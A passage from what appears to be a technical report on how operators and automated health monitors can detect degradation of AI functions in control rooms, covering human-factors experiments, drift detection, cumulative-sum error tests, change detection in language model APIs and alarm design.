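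Experiments that count detection as the only success overlook that a crew can handle an accident safely without knowing which instrument is wrong, provided the procedures and automatic protection still work. The simulator's logs showed that automatic safety systems acted during the scenarios, so the crew was not solely responsible for the safe outcome. For an AI function, the equivalent would be a procedure that stays safe even when the AI's advice is wrong. The grid operators would have no such procedure if they had stopped running their older power-flow study.

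The Halden crews benefited from pointing things out to each other, but adding people helps little if they all wait for the same automated warning. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

### Sudden failure and gradual decline

When a level reading falls from 60% to zero in a second, an operator has two very different values to compare, but a reading that loses one percentage point a week may never look odd on any single shift. Most of the experiments tested abrupt changes, partly because they are easier to fit into a half-hour session.

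One experiment could have compared how well people detect sudden and gradual sensor failures. According to the NRC, Moray and colleagues showed nine plant disturbances to undergraduates, graduate students and professional nuclear operators. In one disturbance, a pressure reading dropped suddenly to zero, and in another, a level reading drifted from its normal value to zero. A graphical display improved detection and diagnosis overall, but the researchers did not analyse the effects of the sensor failures separately.

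St-Cyr and Vicente tested something closer to gradual decline. In work that the NRC also reviews, 20 students controlled a simulated system of two water tanks, keeping each at the right temperature and level. For 60 trials the sensors had the amount of random error typical in industry. The researchers then increased the error every ten trials, to two, three, five, seven and ten times the original.

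As the error grew, participants took longer to bring the system to a steady state, but their control did not always become less stable. Participants with the simpler of two displays controlled the system less smoothly as the error began to grow, but at the two highest levels of error they controlled it as smoothly as they had at the start. St-Cyr and Vicente suspected that these participants had changed their strategy, but lacked the data to confirm it. People may therefore be able to adapt when information gets worse in steps.

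Random error is easier to notice than most of what can go wrong with an AI function because it makes the readings jitter, whereas the grid tool's underestimate of 74% would stay constant. The researchers also measured how well participants controlled the tanks, which is different from whether they noticed that the sensors had got worse.

For a forecast with scattered errors, simple probability limits what even an ideal observer could notice. Imagine an operator who knows that the grid tool's error rate is either 5% or 10%, learns the truth after every forecast and never forgets a result. She wants to keep counting until the record is 20 times as likely under the 10% rate as under the 5% rate. If the rate really has risen to 10%, each checked forecast adds on average

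0.1 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.021

to the logarithm of that ratio. She needs ln 20, or about 3.0, so she has to see roughly 145 forecasts. At 20 checked forecasts a day, that takes about a week. If the error rate jumps to 50% instead, and she compares that rate with 5%, she needs only about four forecasts.

A real operator has far less evidence than this ideal one. If the error rate rises gradually from 5% to 10% over six months, the early weeks provide almost no evidence of the change. When operators miss small or slow degradation, it is therefore often not because they were inattentive.

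### People who receive wrong advice from an AI

Research on AI advice comes largely from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's answer with a known diagnosis. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, collected results from several such experiments to warn nuclear regulators about relying on AI. In one, trainee doctors interpreted electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They were right 57% of the time on their own and 48% of the time when they used a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

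In a larger randomised experiment with clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein reports that across other controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

These figures suggest that a little degradation could cancel the benefit of an AI adviser. Suppose accurate advice adds 2.9 points, biased advice subtracts 11.3, and mixing the two doesn't change how people respond to each. The gain and loss then balance when about one case in five comes with biased advice, since 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. That proportion would differ in a control room, but a tool can become harmful well before most of its advice is bad.

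The medical experiments measured how wrong advice affected decisions. They did not follow people who had worked with a good adviser for weeks while its accuracy slowly fell, so they cannot show when those people would begin to rely on it less. Researchers studying that question would have to decide how soon to tell participants the right answers. If they did so after every case, participants would have far better information than a grid operator has, and the results would overstate how well people in real control rooms notice degradation.

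An experiment on whether operators notice degradation should not count every unchanged habit as a mistake. Suppose a grid operator gets 85% of line loadings right with her old power-flow study and 95% right when she follows the AI tool. If the tool's accuracy drops to 90%, she should still follow it, assuming she cannot tell which forecasts are wrong. She should return to the older study only if the tool's accuracy falls below 85%. An experimenter who recorded only how often she followed the tool might wrongly conclude that she had failed to adjust, so the accuracy of her final decisions is a better measure.

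*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a control room experiment in which 92 people, in four groups of 23, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had a system that filtered out less critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI decision support. Participants had to cope with three faults: a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and a cooling problem that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms.

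All three faults were in the plant, so the experiment tested whether support such as AI helps people when equipment breaks, not whether they notice when the AI gets worse. But its method would suit that second question well. The simulator logged how quickly participants reacted, how many plant displays and procedures they opened, and when they acknowledged or silenced alarms. If researchers made the AI's advice less accurate partway through, they could use the same logs to see when participants began to look for other evidence, even if nobody said that anything was wrong.

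### How far the results apply to real control rooms

Faults are far too common in laboratory experiments to represent normal service. Even the best display in the 2019 experiment failed in one case out of 20, and the Halden crews had faulty readings in four of their five scenarios. Participants soon learn to expect trouble. The Sandia operators said they spent the first day trying to diagnose what was happening, then switched to following the procedures, as they would at work. People who expect faults probably find more of them, so detection rates in service are likely to be lower than in these experiments.

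The choice of participants, however, may make the experiments understate how well operators notice degradation. The water tank experiment used students, and the 92 people in the formaldehyde plant experiment were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. Experienced operators know which readings normally move together, and they can phone a colleague in the field. The Sandia crew had no such colleague and asked the researchers to include one next time. According to Stein, experts are generally less likely than novices to make errors by following automation, but they still make them.

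Self-reports are a poor substitute for observation. Stein describes pilots who had said that a false automated alert would not lead them to shut down an engine, but who shut it down when such an alert came up in a simulator. Operators who promise to double-check an AI tool may also mean it and still fail to do so.

The studies also involved different types of failure, which limits the comparison. Lecture slides from SINTEF (2024), a Norwegian research institute, set out Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between elementary failures of automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power, and systemic ones, such as a faulty sensor feeding it bad information. In the flight simulation the automation itself missed malfunctions, so the failure was elementary. At Halden and Sandia the readings were wrong, and the crews had to interpret them without an automated adviser. A stuck thermometer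 that spoils the grid tool's forecast combines the two problems. The operator sees only the forecast, which already contains the error, and not the temperature or the calculation behind it. Bye, Gran and colleagues at Halden suspect that such layers make failures harder to handle, and warn in *Digital I&C Safety Assurance and Human Performance* that people may find failures in digital systems difficult, especially failures in automation.

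Finally, this evidence includes very few professional crews. The two Halden crews each faced four degraded scenarios, which makes eight attempts. They missed some of the faults, but even eight detections would have been weak evidence of reliable detection, because crews who miss 31% of faults on average would still catch all eight in about one in 20 such experiments. The Sandia experiment adds a single pair of operators, who went through similar accidents several times in one week.

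## What can a system measure about its own health?

Operators busy with other work notice some degradation late and some not at all, so a control room that depends on an AI function needs a health monitor. Like the operators, the monitor usually cannot check an output against the correct answer until after they have used it. It therefore has to combine quick measurements that reveal little about accuracy with slower ones that reveal more.

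| Measurement | What it detects | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and freshness | A stopped program, old data | Seconds to minutes | Wrong output that arrives on time |
| Range and consistency of inputs | Broken sensors, missing data | Minutes to hours | Wrong values that look plausible together |
| Comparison with a physical model | Output that does not fit the physics | Minutes | Errors that the physical model shares |
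| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar conditions | At once for one odd case, weeks for a slow shift | New behaviour in familiar conditions |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that only one model makes | At once for a large gap | Errors that both models make |
| Error rate against ground truth | Any loss of accuracy in the checked cases | Days to weeks, plus the wait for the answer | Trouble in rarely checked cases |
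| Test cases with known answers | A changed model or changed software | At the next test | Drift and faulty live inputs |
| Operator overrides | Errors that operators recognise | Weeks | Errors that they do not recognise |

Most of the evidence on these measurements comes from medicine and online services, not from control rooms. Even in medicine, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation-based feasibility study, mentions only a few recent reports on monitors in actual use.

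### Heartbeats and fresh data

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs. A separate program, called a watchdog, monitors the signal and notifies someone when it stops. If the grid tool sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and the watchdog allows three missed signals, the operators learn of a crash within about two minutes.

North American grid rules now similarly require that operators be notified when their alarm processor fails, as FirstEnergy's did. WECC's *TOP-010-1* reproduces the requirement, and NERC's explanatory notes, *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), give heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples.

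A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. FirstEnergy's diagnostics correctly showed that its alarm program was running, but the program was producing no alarms. A better check sends a test input through the whole system and confirms that the expected output appears. If FirstEnergy had sent a harmless test alarm through the program every five minutes in August 2003, the first test alarm that failed to appear would have revealed the fault by about 14:19. For the grid tool, the watchdog could check that a new forecast for every line has reached the operators' screen.

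A freshness check compares the age of data with a limit. If a forecast should update every hour, one that is 90 minutes old is late. The check has to cover the inputs too, because a tool that runs on time with three-hour-old weather data still gives its forecast a current timestamp. One remedy is to attach the timestamp of the oldest input to every output.

### Checks on the inputs

Grid control rooms already have criteria for doubting a measurement. NERC lists values outside a set range, measurements that have not updated within a set time and manually entered values that replace measured ones. AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation*, adds missing values, outliers and shifts in the distribution of each input. It describes common practice and gives no evidence of how well the checks work.

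The thermometer stuck at 12 °C passes a range check, since 12 °C is an ordinary temperature. It also passes the check for old data if it keeps sending the same reading on time. A separate check for values that never change would catch it after a few hours. A comparison with a neighbouring thermometer could catch it sooner, and engineers can extend that comparison to any number of inputs. Let the vector *x* hold the current inputs, *μ* their averages in the training data and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and which ones move together. The Mahalanobis distance *D* measures how unusual the whole combination is:

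*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Two nearby thermometers might have readings with a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations above their averages, as they might on an ordinary hot day, *D* is about 2.1. If one reads two standard deviations above its average and the other two below, *D* is about 8.9, although neither reading is more unusual on its own than before.

A large *D* can also mean that the sensors are fine and the weather is unlike anything in the training data. The monitor can flag a single odd hour immediately, but a slow change in the mix of cases takes much longer to detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, gradually raised the proportion of men in a set of chest X-rays. Their detector never found the change with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did once the increase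 reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to take that many X-rays. The grid tool receives new weather data every hour, but each hour's weather resembles the last, so 4,000 hourly readings contain less information than 4,000 X-rays of different people.

The detector's sensitivity also depended on what had changed. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain why. A monitor that passes a test with one kind of drift may therefore be slow to detect another.

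### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Inputs can change without making the output worse. Kore and colleagues also ran their detectors on real data from a Canadian hospital group, part of a collection of 239,235 X-rays from before and after Covid-19 arrived. The detector that used both the images and the model's outputs flagged the first wave with some delay, but the model's overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. Similarly, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found measurable shifts in the inputs to a fraud detector but no statistically significant drop in performance.

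Drift does not always make a model less accurate. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) gives one reason, which is that the new cases may lie far from the point where the model's answer would change. If mild nights lower a power line's loading from 40% to 35% of its limit, a tool that predicts overloads is still right to predict none. Drift can even improve accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model of income in 1990s census data was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on the men whose data had served as its reference.

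Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created drift that could not cause harm. They altered a chest X-ray model's internal representation of images only in directions that its last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the representation raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or rotating them, the alarm rates were 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

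Monitoring only the outputs is also insufficient. In the same experiment, some output measurements predicted the loss in one accuracy score better than the representation did, but a measurement of the representation best predicted the loss in two others. Both models fell short of the researchers' own minimum standard on these images, so the exact rates may not apply to a better model.

The opposite case is more dangerous. The new batteries on the grid are an example, because they affect line loading but not the tool's inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states formally that, without correct answers, a detector can find a change in P(*x*), or in both P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*), but not in P(*y* | *x*) alone. Normal readings from an input monitor are therefore no evidence that the tool is still accurate.

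A monitor that detects a shift in the inputs cannot estimate the damage without information about the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The recorded data shifted in a similar way in both, but only the real drop in activity made customers more likely to leave.

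A common way to estimate current accuracy is to give more weight to past cases, with known answers, that resemble the new inputs. When customers had really changed, this estimate was off from the true score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. With the software fault, reweighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by 0.09. Reweighting would fail in the same way on the grid if a thermometer stuck at 12 °C during a heatwave, because the tool's record on days that really were cool doesn't show how accurate it will be on hot days recorded as cool.

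Leest and colleagues propose reproducing known faults on old data. A grid engineer could take last summer's inputs, replace one station's temperature with a constant 12 °C, rerun the tool and count the errors against the recorded loading. The result might be surprising, since the researchers note that losing a whole group of inputs can make little difference, while a short delay in another input does substantial damage.

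### Comparing the output with a second calculation

Power flows obey known physical laws, so the operators' older power-flow study can also calculate the loading of a line. If the study gives 85% where the AI tool gives 74%, and the two normally agree within four points, the monitor can flag the difference before the hour in question arrives, even if nobody yet knows which is right. The physical calculation can be wrong too, as when MISO's flowgate monitor in 2003 still included a line that had failed. A study of tomorrow's flows also needs a demand forecast, and if it uses the AI tool's forecast, it will reproduce that forecast's errors and the comparison won't reveal them.

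A second trained model can provide the comparison where no physical model exists. If both models are wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong in 9.5% of cases. If the main model's error rate doubles to 10%, that proportion rises to 14%. The monitor can track this proportion across all forecasts without waiting for ground truth, while the engineer checks only 20 forecasts each day.

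The calculation fails if the models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For people, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging three forecasts with equally large, independent errors would cut the typical error by 42%, but at a correlation of 0.77 the cut is only about 8%. The correlation could be higher or lower for models of line loading than for language models forecasting events. Engineers can measure it from past errors before they rely on a second model.

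### Counting errors with a cumulative sum

Comparing forecasts with ground truth is the only direct way to detect that the grid tool has become less accurate. The engineer who checks 20 forecasts a day could sound an alarm whenever four or more are wrong. This would produce a false alarm about once every 63 days at the healthy error rate of 5%, and an alarm about once every seven or eight days if the rate rose to 10%. But the rule counts each day's errors separately, so a run of days with three errors each never triggers it.

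A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps the earlier results. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes. The engineer first chooses two error rates, the healthy one, *p*₀ = 5%, and one that he wants to detect quickly, *p*₁ = 10%. Each checked forecast then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable its result is at 10% than at 5%:

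- an error scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693
- a correct forecast scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

The sum *S* starts at zero, and the engineer updates it after every checked forecast with score *W*:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *W*ₙ)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. It takes 13 correct forecasts to cancel the effect of one error on *S*. A healthy tool produces 19 correct forecasts for each error on average, so *S* keeps returning to zero. At a 10% error rate, the tool averages only nine, so *S* climbs.

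*Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, explains that the sum never falls below zero because a good record would otherwise hide a later decline. After a healthy year of 7,300 checks, a sum without this limit would stand at about −122. If the error rate then doubled, the sum would take about ten months to climb back to zero.

Two averages describe how such a test behaves. At a 10% error rate *S* gains *d*₁ = 0.0207 per forecast on average. At 5% it loses *d*₀ = 0.0167, apart from the resets at zero. The standard approximation, due to Abraham Wald, gives

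checks until detection ≈ (*h* + e⁻ʰ − 1)/*d*₁

checks between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − *h* − 1)/*d*₀

With *h* = 5, the alarm detects a doubled error rate after about 194 checks and gives a false alarm about every 8,500 checks. At 20 checks a day, that means detection after about ten days and a false alarm about every 14 months.

| Threshold *h* | Checks until detection | Time at 20 a day | Checks between false alarms | Time at 20 a day |
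|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 5 days | 960 | 7 weeks |
| 4 | 146 | 7 days | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 5 | 194 | 10 days | 8,500 | 14 months |
| 6 | 242 | 12 days | 23,700 | 3¼ years |

Lowering the threshold by one detects a change about two and a half days sooner but makes false alarms roughly three times as frequent. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it, so a slightly longer delay makes false alarms much rarer. At *h* = 4 the test detects a change about as quickly as the daily rule of four errors, with fewer than half as many false alarms. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM updated after every item detects a change in a proportion substantially faster than the usual chart of batches.

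Both times are somewhat longer than the table shows, because the sum usually jumps a little past the threshold and Wald's formula doesn't account for this. More importantly, the count starts only when ground truth arrives, so for forecasts made a week ahead, a detection time of ten days becomes 17.

The size of the decline matters even more. If the error rate jumps to 50%, the same test needs about 16 checks, which takes less than a day. If the rate rises only to 7%, the test needs about 800 checks, or 40 days, because the engineer tuned it for a rate of 10%.

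The engineer's estimate of the healthy error rate also has to be accurate. If the engineer assumes 5% but the tool was wrong in 6% of cases all along, then with *h* = 5, false alarms would come about every three and a half months instead of every 14 months. The engineer could easily make that mistake during the first two months of service, because after 1,000 checked forecasts the standard error of a measured 5% is still 0.7 percentage points.

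If ten days is too slow, running more checks helps more than lowering the threshold. With 100 checks a day and a threshold of about 6.6, detection takes under three days, and false alarms stay 14 months apart. The formulas assume that errors are independent, but 100 forecasts made on the same hot afternoon may all be wrong for the same reason, so the real gain would be smaller.

Other methods make fewer assumptions but are slower. *When to Trust a PFN* calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than a margin *Δ*, set so that *e*^(−*NΔ*²) = 5%, where *N* is the number of checked cases. By that standard, the grid engineer would need about 1,200 checks, or two months, to establish a five-point drop.

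Repeating an ordinary significance test every day and sounding an alarm at the first positive result can also produce too many false alarms. In simulations in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated tests without a correction had a false alarm rate far above the intended 5%, while CUSUM-type monitors stayed close to it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that also limits the chance of a false alarm. It sounds an alarm only when the model's average loss since deployment exceeds its normal level by more than an allowed amount, so harmless drift does not trigger it.

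The CUSUM also works for quantities that vary continuously, such as the distance of inputs from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), the common settings subtract half a standard deviation from each deviation and set the threshold at four standard deviations. For independent, normally distributed readings, these settings detect a shift of one standard deviation after about eight readings and give a false alarm about every 170 readings. With hourly readings, that is about one false alarm a week, which is probably too many for a control room. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM to check whether events still happen as often as a model's probabilities predict.

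### When ground truth is late or altered

*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) points out that many well-known drift detectors assume the correct answer arrives with the input. The paper combines six detectors to give an early indication of drift before the answers arrive. Since drift may be harmless, a sensible response to the early signal is to check more cases, for example 100 forecasts a day instead of 20, until the cause is clear.

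Operators can also change the outcome by acting on a forecast, so the monitor may count correct warnings as false. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) examines the same problem in medicine, where doctors treat the patients whom a model flags. A monitor that doesn't account for the treatment can raise alarms too often or too rarely.

One solution in that paper is to count only the cases in which nobody intervened and to give each a weight. If operators act on three in four warnings of a certain kind, each of the remaining warnings counts four times. This requires knowing how often people act in each kind of case, which takes a separate study after the model enters service. The method also has little data where operators nearly always act. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) reports that monitoring only untreated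 patients works best when treatment does not hide the areas where the model has declined most. A grid engineer, unlike a doctor, can use a power-flow study to calculate what the loading would have been without the intervention.

Operators' overrides are quicker to collect, because the software can record each replaced forecast without extra work. But operators override only the errors they recognise. If they catch one error in five and also override 3% of forecasts for other reasons, a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% raises the override rate only from about 4% to 5%. A CUSUM tuned to that change, with the threshold at 5, needs about 3,300 forecasts to detect it, 17 times as many as with direct checks.

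The override rate also depends on the people using the tool. It may rise when a new shift leader distrusts the tool, and it may fall either because the tool has improved or because operators have stopped checking its output. The rate alone is not enough to tell which. Overrides are more useful as a list of cases to check than as a measure of quality.

### Test cases with known answers

A known-answer test runs the AI function on a fixed set of stored inputs and compares its output with the correct answers. The grid engineer might store 200 past situations with their measured loading and run the test every night. Most forecasting models return the same output for the same input, so any difference from the night before shows that the model, its settings or the software around it has changed. The engineer can therefore detect an unannounced update within a day, without using statistics.

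The test also shows whether the new version is better or worse, provided the set includes the right cases. If the supplier's update improves forecasts on average but worsens them for the two busiest lines, a set with only three cases from those lines may not reveal the decline. The engineer should therefore choose cases by how much an error would matter, not only by how often each situation occurs.

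A test that uses stored inputs bypasses the live sensors, so a stuck thermometer does not affect the result. Drift does not affect it either, because the stored answers come from the grid's past behavior. The sepsis model at Michigan would presumably have passed such a test in April 2020 with the same score as in January.

### Language models as advisers

Suppose a control room uses a language model on a supplier's servers to suggest diagnoses. The supplier may change the model without telling anyone. Checking for changes by simply comparing successive answers to the same question gives constant false alarms, because the wording can vary even when nothing has changed.

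*You've Changed* (2025) sends the model a fixed set of prompts at different times and applies a statistical test to the resulting samples of text. This method can detect a replaced model and some attacks that hide extra instructions in the model's input, but it needs fairly large samples, which cost money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cuts the cost by requesting a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recording the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. These probabilities can reveal changes too small to alter the visible answer.

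The researchers applied this method every hour for more than four months to 189 language model endpoints from ten providers. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of these changes involved models whose files are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier changes, two replied that they could not share details, so the suspected changes remain unconfirmed. Some services do not reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap test for users who see only the text.

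These tests can show that something has changed, but not whether it has become worse. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests, such as the first of Anthropic's 2025 faults in its early stages. To learn whether the advice has become worse, a plant needs questions about its own equipment, with answers that its engineers have agreed on, and enough questions to distinguish a decline from chance.

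A second language model can grade thousands of a system's answers, but it may accept errors that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors. As a result, models used as graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves.

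In a control room, this could hide part of a decline. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10% of cases. The grader would itself answer half of those cases wrongly, and 60% of those wrong answers would match the adviser's. The grader then passes 30% of the adviser's errors and reports an error rate of 7%, or more if it also marks some good answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of grader and graded model against ground truth, so engineers still have to grade a sample themselves.

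Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A method that requires fewer resources is to ask the same model the same question several times and treat variation as a sign of error. This catches errors that come from guessing. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and measured how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For one Llama model on science questions, checking for variation scored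 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they didn't. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on consistent errors, scoring 0.63 rather than 0.76.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many consistent ones. The largest model compared had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. If it does, variation between answers will become a less useful sign of error as models improve, because the remaining errors will mostly be consistent.

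Tan and colleagues had more success using a different model as a checker. They trained a small program to spot errors from the second model's internal state as it read the first model's answer. The score on consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.87 when the checker came from another family and was much larger than the model under test, even without the first model's internal state. A larger model from another family consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. Kim and colleagues found a higher figure, 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. A second model can catch many errors, but it will miss those it shares with the first.

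### A monitor that fails with the AI function

The same weakness affects any monitor that shares something with the function it checks. If the grid tool and its monitor use the same weather feed, one bad feed can spoil both the forecast and the comparison. If they run on the same server, one crash can stop both, and the operators will see neither a forecast nor a warning.

NERC's rule for alarm software at first called for an independent monitor, but the drafters removed the word "independent" for clarity. The monitor may now be an application within the same system, as long as a failure of the alarm processor does not make the monitor fail at the same time. A monitor should be judged by the failures it shares with the system it monitors, since even one from another supplier can rely on the same weather feed.

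A monitor can miss many more failures if even a few causes disable both it and the AI function it checks. Suppose one failure in ten has such a shared cause, and the monitor misses 5% of the rest. It then misses 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% of all failures. Improving the monitor so that it misses only 1% of the separate failures lowers the total to 10.9%. Keeping the original monitor but halving the proportion of failures with shared causes lowers it to 9.75%, so giving the monitor its own thermometer may help more than improving its algorithm.

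The monitor also needs its own heartbeat and known-answer test. Once a week, an engineer could feed it a copy of the live data with one temperature stuck at 12 °C. If the monitor raises no warning within the expected time, it has failed the test, even if its panel looks normal.

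## When should degradation raise an alarm, and at what threshold?

A health monitor can find many problems that an operator can do nothing about during her shift. A doubled error rate takes days to confirm and perhaps weeks to correct, while a missing forecast on a hot afternoon may leave her only minutes to find a substitute. Industrial alarm standards give a fairly clear rule for telling such cases apart, but less help with the threshold, or how much evidence the monitor needs before it sounds an alarm. Real degradation is rare, so even a good check can produce mostly false alarms.

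### An alarm needs an action

Three documents set the usual alarm rules for process plants such as refineries. ISA-18.2 is a US standard from the International Society of Automation, IEC 62682 is the international standard based on it, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The guide was first published in 1999 and reached its fourth edition in 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). All three deal mainly with plant measurements such as temperature and pressure, so applying them to the health of an AI function extends their original purpose.

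ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) uses ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm: a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* says there should be no alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), the British edition of the international standard, adds that an alarm system should support the response. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, HSE, Britain's safety regulator, expects operators to be able to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse.

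An operator can respond usefully to an alarm without repairing the fault. In the third scenario that Amazu and colleagues ran in their simulated formaldehyde plant, only a field operator could fix the cooling water. The control room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes until it was fixed. Similarly, a grid operator cannot retrain a forecasting model, but she can run the older power-flow study.

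EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) keeps alarms separate from alerts, events and prompts. For an AI function, two alternatives to an alarm are probably enough: a silent notice that operators read when they have time, and a message to the engineers. Five findings from the grid tool's health monitor could be sorted like this:

| Finding | What operators can do about it now | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|
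| No new forecast for 40 minutes, and one line is at 95% of its limit | Run the power-flow study | Operator alarm |
| The AI tool forecasts 74% for a line and the power-flow study gives 85% | Plan with the higher figure | Notice |
| A thermometer has sent the same value for three hours on a quiet night | Treat forecasts for that area with caution | Notice, with a repair request to engineers |
| The running count of errors suggests that the error rate has doubled | Nothing until someone finds the cause | Message to engineers |
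| The nightly test gives different answers from the night before | Nothing until engineers know whether the new version is worse | Message to engineers |

The same finding can warrant a higher priority. If the power-flow study gave 103% instead of 85%, the operators would have to act before the line overheated, so the disagreement would warrant an alarm.

Engineers also need different information from operators. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how work is divided at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, where control room operators respond first to any problem and call in equipment experts for repairs they can't make themselves. The guide recommends designing displays for the operators first and giving other staff separate tools or optional layers, because a display that serves everyone equally is harder to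 use. A six-month chart of the grid tool's error rate should therefore go on the engineer's screen.

A message sent only to engineers may never reach the operators, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. A message about a component should therefore name the function that operators may lose, and someone in engineering must be responsible for telling the operators.

### Priority and time to respond

An alarm is useful only if the time for detection and the time for response fit into the time before harm occurs:

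*t*(detection) + *t*(response) < *t*(harm)

The chemical engineering guide *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the measurement recover. If a line will pass its limit in 30 minutes, that leaves the monitor at most 20 minutes to detect that the forecast is wrong. If detection takes 25 minutes, the designers need a faster check, an automatic response or a larger safety margin on the line, because a louder alarm will not give the operator enough time.

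The time before harm also helps to set an alarm's priority, which operators use to decide what to deal with first when several alarms sound together. EEMUA bases priority on how severe the consequence would be and how soon it would follow. On its scale, a lost forecast that matters in two hours ranks below an ordinary equipment alarm that matters in five minutes, even though engineers may be tempted to give every AI failure a high priority because the technology is new. The IChemE Safety Centre's target is about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. If the high-priority share is much larger, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly.

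For alarms that protect people, Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands (2016), in *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, also consider how much risk the alarm removes. This depends as much on the operators' response as on the monitor. If the monitor detects 95% of dangerous failures and operators respond correctly and in time to 90% of the alarms, they prevent 85.5% of the harm. Raising detection to 99% with better software increases this to 89%, while raising correct responses to 99% with better training or clearer instructions increases it to 94%.

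### Delay, deadband and suppression

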